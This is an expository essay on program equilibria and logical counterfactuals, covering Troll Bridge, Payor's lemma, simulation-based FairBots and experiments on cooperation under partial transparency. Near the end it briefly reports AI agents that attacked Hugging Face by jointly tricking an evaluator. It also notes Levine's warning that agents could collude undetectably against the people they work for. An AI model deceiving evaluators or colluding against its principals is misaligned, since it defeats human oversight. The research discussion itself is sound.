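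Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would be destroyed if it crossed, when it should be unsure. He doesn't object to its refusal to cross, since a proof-based agent can't prove that its logic is consistent and so can't prove that crossing is safe.

### The same argument for an agent with probabilities

Demski argues that even an agent that weighs risks can refuse to cross the bridge. Such an agent ought to do better, because if it thought there was a 1% chance that the troll would destroy the bridge, crossing would have an expected payoff of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

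His agent gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and 0 to whatever PA refutes. It also follows a version of the chicken rule, taking any action it gives probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff conditional on taking it, and stays if they tie. The troll now destroys the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

1. Suppose that PA proves χ and that the agent crosses.
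2. Since PA proves χ, the agent can't have crossed for a higher expected payoff, because the expected payoff of crossing is −10 or undefined. So it gave crossing probability 0, and the chicken rule made it cross.
3. The troll destroys the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
4. So ⊢ □χ → χ, and by Löb's theorem ⊢ χ.

Suppose PA is sound and the agent assigns probability 0 only to statements that PA refutes. Then the chicken rule never makes the agent cross. The agent expects −10 from crossing, so it stays. If we reduce the loss from 10 to 0.000001, the agent still gives up a gain of 10 to avoid that loss. The calculation never uses the 1%, because the proof of χ removes the uncertainty that the agent was supposed to weigh.

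Making the agent cross when there is a tie doesn't help, because Demski then lets the troll destroy the bridge after ties as well. He also connects the chicken rule to exploration through intermediate rules. An agent could take any action to which it assigns probability 0, or any action to which it assigns probability below some small ε, or it could choose each action at random with probability ε. All of these rules make the agent take actions that don't look best. If the troll also punishes exploratory crossings, the argument still works, because given a proof of χ, the agent crosses only by exploring or through the chicken rule, and both lead to −10.

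A learning program that doesn't reason logically can get past this troll, depending on its starting beliefs. If it starts out expecting crossing to be good, it crosses on ordinary rounds, gets 10, and keeps crossing. If it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only when it explores, and each disaster confirms its pessimism. The logical agent refuses to cross regardless of its starting beliefs.

Real agents don't know every consequence of their beliefs, and a reader objected that an agent that hasn't found the proof of χ may cross. If □χ instead means "the agent finds a proof of χ", the ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski replied that Critch's bounded version of the theorem should work in its place, but acknowledged that this needs further assumptions, since a limited search may miss the proof.

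Demski claims that a logical inductor that explores may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each round, until it finds the argument and stops. *Troll Bridge* omits the proof, and *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* contains a sketch that he said he hadn't checked in detail. A commenter doubted it and suggested testing a case in which a trader who wants to cross starts with 90% of the money. Demski answered that this trader would immediately lose all its money if the price of χ jumped to 1 as soon as the theorem prover proved χ. He conceded that the proof might fail for an inductor whose prices approach 1 quickly but don't jump to it.

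*Passing Troll Bridge* describes an inductor designed to block this argument. The inductor limits the number of bets a trader can make, so a proof of χ need not convince the agent, and □χ → χ can fail. The modified inductor seems to cross the bridge, although one step remains unproved and the post calls the design "horribly hacky". The argument is therefore well established for the two idealised agents but only plausible for logical inductors.

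### Is refusing a mistake?

One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the proof-based agent's reasoning was sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is good, and therefore that its logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will be destroyed. Another reader argued that the agent correctly describes the kind of program it is, since anyone who saw this program crossing could infer that PA was inconsistent.

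Eisenstat objects that this is the wrong way to evaluate an action. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, he observes that the argument goes from the action back to the proof search that caused it, and from there to the inconsistency of PA. The logic is valid, but when we ask what an action would lead to, we normally follow its effects and hold its causes fixed. Another commenter similarly said that the implication is right for an observer predicting the agent but wrong for the agent while it is deciding.

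Demski compared the reasoning to that of a chess player who sees that exposing the queen would force checkmate in four moves. The player reflects that only poor players expose their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and so rejects a winning move. When questioned, Demski conceded that a foolish-looking move can be good evidence of foolish moves to come, but he held that the inference is circular if the move looks foolish only because of the mistakes it is supposed to predict. He was willing to consider that the proof-based agent's reasoning might be sane, but thought the probabilistic agent's was completely wrong.

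That distinction seems right. The proof-based agent cannot act without a proof of safety, and it has none. The probabilistic agent can take risks, and it has no good reason to ignore both the probability and the size of the loss.

*Musings on Exploration* objects that Troll Bridge is a poor argument against this way of deciding, because some version of the troll plausibly defeats almost any agent. A reader of *Troll Bridge* tried to construct a troll that destroys the bridge whenever an agent crosses despite a proof that crossing is bad. Demski replied that this troll simply punishes every agent that doesn't follow the disputed practice of treating proofs as forecasts. The original troll makes a stronger argument because it punishes only agents that cross for reasons their own designers would call bad.

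In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski suggests blocking the step from "PA proves that crossing is bad" to "the agent doesn't cross" by having the agent keep separate estimates of each action's outcome, which a proof of χ wouldn't automatically change. If the estimates are +10 for crossing and 0 for staying, the agent would cross for a good reason and get 10 even if PA proved χ, so the argument lacks the premise that Löb's theorem requires. Demski also argues that these estimates should agree with the agent's conditional expectations in practice, because otherwise someone could offer it a set of bets that guarantees a loss. He hadn't constructed an agent that meets both requirements.

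### Payor's lemma with probabilities

The self-reference that makes the agent fail at the bridge also lets FairBots cooperate, and it would be worth keeping that cooperation when probability replaces proof. Payor's lemma looks more promising for this than Löb's theorem. Let p(x) be the probability of x, fix a threshold such as 0.9, and let Bx mean "p(x) is greater than 0.9". The proof of Löb's theorem needs a counterpart of P2, by which B(x → y) and Bx together imply By. This fails for probabilities, because if x → y and x each have probability 0.91, y may have a probability of only 0.82.

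Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* needs only two weaker assumptions. The first is that if ⊢ x, then ⊢ p(x) = 1. The second is that if ⊢ x → y, then ⊢ p(x) ≤ p(y). Under these assumptions, the lemma states that if ⊢ B(Bx → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The earlier proof of Payor's lemma still works with B in place of □. Only two of its steps used P1 and P2, and the two assumptions justify those steps for B. The second assumption lets us infer ⊢ Bx → B(Bx → x) from ⊢ x → (Bx → x), and the first lets us infer ⊢ B(Bx → x) from ⊢ Bx → x.

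If x is the statement "everyone in the group cooperates", each agent can cooperate when it is more than 90% confident that the group will cooperate if the group is believed to cooperate. The lemma then implies that everyone cooperates, without any agent having to wait for a proof.

The proof is correct, but it is uncertain whether the two assumptions can hold for genuine probabilities. They hold trivially if p assigns 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything else, but then a sentence and its negation can both get 0, and Bx means the same as □x. Demski wasn't sure the assumptions were reasonable, and he left open whether they were consistent with the 2013 framework of Christiano and colleagues, in which sentences can mention their own probabilities.

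Yudhister Kumar claimed in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* that the lemma holds in a self-referential probabilistic logic. He later added a note that the post's framing was somewhat confused and that readers shouldn't take it literally, though he stood by some of its core intuitions. The LessWrong entry *Payor’s Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still says that a probabilistic version would let agents cooperate under uncertainty "if it works out".

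## Judging what a result says beyond its model

Two DupocBots cooperate if their proof budget is large enough. To apply this result to other programs, we need to know which details of the model it depends on. We can test this by changing a detail and checking whether the result still holds. For example, we can change the proof system, let the programs predict each other without proofs, or give them only partial information about their opponents.

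DupocBot's cooperation with its copy doesn't depend much on the proof system. Critch's argument works in any system that can write large numbers compactly and verify its own short proofs efficiently enough. Switching between such systems may change the budget at which cooperation starts, but not the outcome for large budgets.

DupocBot's win against CupodBot depends more on the details of the proof system, because the swap argument works only if exchanging the actions leaves the proof exactly the same length. Suppose a system included the action axiom of Duclaux and colleagues in only one order, and deriving the other order took 20 symbols. Exchanging the actions could then turn a proof of k symbols into one of k + 20, so one program's search might succeed while the other's failed.

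### Predicting an opponent by running it

A program can also predict its opponent by simulating it, but if both programs always do this, the simulations never end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program called the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without simulating. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent plays against it and copies the result. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

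Suppose two copies play each other with ε = 0.1:

1. The first copy cooperates outright with probability 0.1. Otherwise it simulates the second.
2. The simulated second copy also cooperates outright with probability 0.1. Otherwise it simulates the first, and so on.
3. The chance that the chain continues beyond n runs is 0.9ⁿ, which tends to 0. The average chain has ten runs, including the first.
4. The last program in the chain cooperates outright. Every earlier one copies the program it simulated, so they all cooperate.

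To see whether a player could gain by switching programs, suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the payoffs from the earlier matches, mutual defection pays 1. Cooperating costs the opponent 1, and it gains 2 if the other player cooperates. So its expected payoff is

1 − p + 2(ε + (1 − ε)p) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

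If ε is below ½, this is highest when p = 1, so two of these programs form a program equilibrium. With ε = 0.1, DefectBot gets 1.2 against this program, while a cooperator gets 2.

Changing the mechanism therefore preserves cooperation but not complete safety. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, while the ε-grounded version cooperates with one 10% of the time and averages 0.9 against DefectBot. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain of simulations longer, with an average of a thousand runs at ε = 0.001. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also lists long run times as a weakness of the program.

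The advantage of simulation is that a program can run an opponent it can't analyse. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider simulation more practical than proof because it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do.

Simulation becomes harder with three players. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability ε = 0.1 and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each run then starts 1.8 new ones on average. A run ends only if the program cooperates outright or both of the runs it starts end, so the chance q that it ends satisfies q = 0.1 + 0.9q². The relevant solution is q = 1/9, or about 11%. The game finishes only if all three players' programs do, which has a probability of (1/9)³, or about 0.14%.

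Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids this problem but can leave a program unable to tell whom to punish. If player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, player 2 may have defected first or may have been punishing player 3. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats this count as the number of earlier rounds. It then simulates the players on shortened sequences, which correspond to earlier rounds, so the simulations must end. This lets the programs sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could force it down to. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that without shared randomness, simulation can't sustain all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows.

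### Which cooperation needs Löb's theorem

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, asks whether programs that simulate cooperate with programs that search for proofs. For FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot, the answer uses Löb's theorem:

1. If PA proves that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot does too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
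3. So PA proves that if the ε-grounded FairBot provably cooperates, it cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that it cooperates, and FairBot finds the proof.

CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, doesn't need the theorem here. If CIMCIC replaces FairBot, line 2 is the implication it has to prove. When CIMCIC plays against a copy of itself, both sides of the implication are the same statement, so the proof is again immediate.

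Two CliqueBots cooperate without Löb's theorem, and so do two ε-grounded FairBots. The theorem, or a substitute such as Payor's lemma, matters when a program cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and the opponent's cooperation depends on the program's own. So we can't infer that two programs used this kind of reasoning just because they cooperated after reading each other's code.

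PrudentBot needs an adjustment to cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot, which sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld changes PrudentBot's second test so that the opponent only has to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. With ε = 0.1, the two programs cooperate and get 2 each if θ is 0.9. If θ is 0.95, PrudentBot defects and gets 1.2 on average, while the ε-grounded FairBot gets 0.9.

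### When programs have only partial information

Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that don't see their opponent's code. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Their main library has eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot, TitForTatBot, DBot, OBot and EBot. OBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. EBot defects against any opponent that cooperates with DefectBot, and cooperates with the others if they cooperate with CooperateBot or MirrorBot.

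In the first model, the programs can see everything and players may choose a program at random. The resulting equilibria fall into three groups, in which mutual cooperation has probability 1, 11/18 or 0. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. In one of these, they choose CooperateBot with probability ⅔ and DupocBot with probability ⅓. DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot, so it averages 2, which is no more than the cooperators get. If CooperateBot were any more common in this mixture, DefectBot would earn more than the cooperators.

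Duclaux and colleagues also simulate populations in which programs meet at random and those with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 of their random starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot survived together.

In the experiments with partial information, each program instead receives a belief, which gives a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing. The program works out what it would do against each one, adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed level called its caution. Suppose DupocBot's belief gives 0.5 to DupocBot, 0.3 to TitForTatBot and 0.2 to DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 0.8. It cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if its caution is 0.9. DupocBot can now be exploited, because it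 may cooperate when its opponent is DefectBot.

The beliefs favour programs that resemble the actual opponent. One version measures resemblance by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently, and the other compares the structure of their code. Transparency is the average fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, or three yes-or-no questions. A transparency of 0 leaves all 3 bits of uncertainty, 0.48 leaves 1.56, and 1 leaves none.

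Duclaux and colleagues tested transparency in steps of 0.01 and found the lowest level at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

| Caution | Threshold, similarity of behaviour | Threshold, similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual defection is always an equilibrium too, but every simulated population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. With caution 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, while every population reaches full cooperation at 0.48.

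Very little information can be enough. At a transparency of 0.14, a program has about as much uncertainty as if it faced one of six equally likely opponents. The kind of information also matters. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always switch to a program that takes a different action but looks the same to the opponent, pure program equilibria produce only the equilibria of the original game, in this case mutual defection. For example, a program might cooperate on a known set of test inputs and defect in the actual game. An opponent that observed only the tests couldn't detect the switch.

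### What the thresholds depend on

Part of this pattern comes from how the programs work. For a given belief, each program either cooperates or defects, so cooperation and payoffs can change only in jumps, when a total probability crosses the caution level. The result for caution 1 also follows from the set-up. Below full transparency, every belief gives some probability to DefectBot, so DupocBot can never be certain that it faces a program it would cooperate with. Beyond what follows from the set-up, the experiments show that full cooperation appears at a single level of transparency and remains available above it.

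That finding depends on the convention for undecided matches. The main library contains two, DupocBot against DBot and against EBot, and the results above assume that the proofs DupocBot needs don't fit its budget. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed that they do fit, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation at full transparency. With partial transparency, full cooperation was still possible when transparency was high, but at higher levels of caution it also appeared in separate ranges of low transparency, so there was no longer a single threshold.

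The result also depends on which programs are available. At full transparency, Duclaux and colleagues tried libraries of seven, ten and twelve programs. Every population reached full cooperation with seven programs, but only 97.5% did with ten. The library of ten adds CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot. DupocTrollBot defects against DupocBot and cooperates with every other program, including DefectBot, so it gives defectors an advantage over DupocBot. The library of twelve also includes CIMCIC, which DupocTrollBot cooperates with, and every population again reached full cooperation.

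The safer conclusion from these comparisons is that cooperation doesn't require complete access to the opponent's code. They don't show how other libraries would affect the thresholds for partial transparency. The figures 0.14 and 0.07 describe eight particular programs and shouldn't guide decisions about real systems.

### Do actual programs cooperate by proof?

In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) interviews Oesterheld and describes a tournament, run on the prediction-market site Manifold, for programs that could read each other's code. Entrants wrote short JavaScript programs, which were disqualified if they ran too long. Many programs searched the opponent's code for a piece of text that would, by itself, mean "I will cooperate with you". Filan thinks this strategy doesn't quite make sense but was better than nothing when programs had little time to compute.

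Oesterheld recalls that programs made similar checks in an earlier tournament, probably the one Alex Mennen organised on LessWrong in 2013. They looked for particular words in the opponent's code, and he thinks the winner contained such words but defected anyway. None of the strategies he and Filan describe searches for a proof, and the limits on length and running time in the Manifold tournament made proof search unattractive. These contests are therefore weak evidence about what programs would do with more resources.

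Language models can read code without proving anything about it. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a model to write an agent's strategy as source code in response to the opponent's source code. After the strategy plays the game, the model revises it using the payoffs and tests of whether the code runs properly. This worked in several simple coordination games and in Level-Based Foraging, a cooperative task on a grid. Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (NeurIPS 2025) with first using language models as approximate interpreters in such games. That earlier work relied mainly on prompting the models to reason about the code.

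These methods replace proof with a model's interpretation of the code, which may be wrong, so they lack FairBot's guarantee against exploitation. Lin and colleagues also report mainly coordination tasks, where players have less reason to exploit each other than in the prisoner's dilemma. Their work shows that programs can adapt to each other's code, but it doesn't test whether programs still cooperate when they could gain by defecting.

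Duclaux and colleagues mention a different kind of cooperation, from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. The agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. The attack is a reason to study cooperation between AI agents, but it isn't evidence that these agents cooperated by reading each other's code or proving theorems about each other.

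### Does it matter that real systems don't use proofs?

In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld asks which programs anyone could prove things about in practice. Lin and colleagues object that no general method can verify arbitrary programs. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out proofs about programs that people design to be easy to verify. They also call the approach brittle to trivial changes in code. This criticism fits CliqueBot better than FairBot, which cooperates with a rewritten copy of itself.

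People might have reasons to design such programs. Oesterheld's example is a charity that publishes the code of the AI system allocating its donations, so that other charities can respond to it. Institutions already do something similar when they publish laws or commit to not negotiating with terrorists. But each side has to benefit from being transparent. When Filan points out that programs already trade with each other on the stock market, Oesterheld replies that trading is roughly zero-sum, so firms don't want competitors to know how their programs work.

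Filan also offers a less literal defence, in which proofs represent well-founded beliefs. The models are then useful if something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs, which he says it may or may not. Oesterheld shares this interpretation but acknowledges that the model is far from anything real. The defence is a reasonable motive for research, but it doesn't yet justify applying the theorems to systems that reason with probabilities, because the probabilistic version of Payor's lemma relies on assumptions that may not hold for those systems.

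### Worst cases and typical cases

Another objection is that logical counterexamples mislead us about typical cases. A proof that some opponent defeats PrudentBot doesn't show how often PrudentBot will meet that opponent. The simulations with troll programs support this objection to some extent, since adding two trolls reduced the share of fully cooperative populations only from 100% to 97.5%. But that figure comes from random mixtures of ten programs that researchers chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often such opponents would occur in practice.

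Worst cases are still useful for testing general claims, because one counterexample refutes a claim about every opponent. They also matter when an opponent can read a program's code and look for a weakness, since the average over a random population is then the wrong measure.

A typical case is also hard to define. Oesterheld wants cooperation to survive harmless changes to a program, but he says researchers haven't settled which changes count as harmless. For example, should a program punish an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time, and if so, how much? When he and his co-authors presented their work on simulation at a conference, a game theorist found it strange that they had no formal definition of robustness.

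### Was the effort better spent elsewhere?

In January 2024, MIRI moved policy and public communication ahead of research, saying it had become more pessimistic that technical alignment work would succeed in time unless policy changes gave researchers longer. This judgement about alignment research in general gives some support to people who think the effort should have gone elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the theorems are irrelevant.

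Levine still encourages mathematicians to work on these problems. He expects programs that can read each other to become a natural model for AI agents that do business together, and he thinks researchers have explored very little of the subject. He also warns that such agents could collude against the people they work for in ways people can't detect, so the research can also be used to find out what information makes collusion possible. He suggests that not building more powerful AI may be the safest course until there is a sound science of AI, a view that is compatible with his support for this research.

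Duclaux and colleagues take up the second use by treating transparency as something a designer can control. They hope that tools for studying the internal computations of neural networks will show which features let one system predict another, but they acknowledge that the theory needs much more work before it applies to realistic systems. The best answer to the objection would be a case where this theory changed how someone built or monitored a real system, but none of these researchers reports one.
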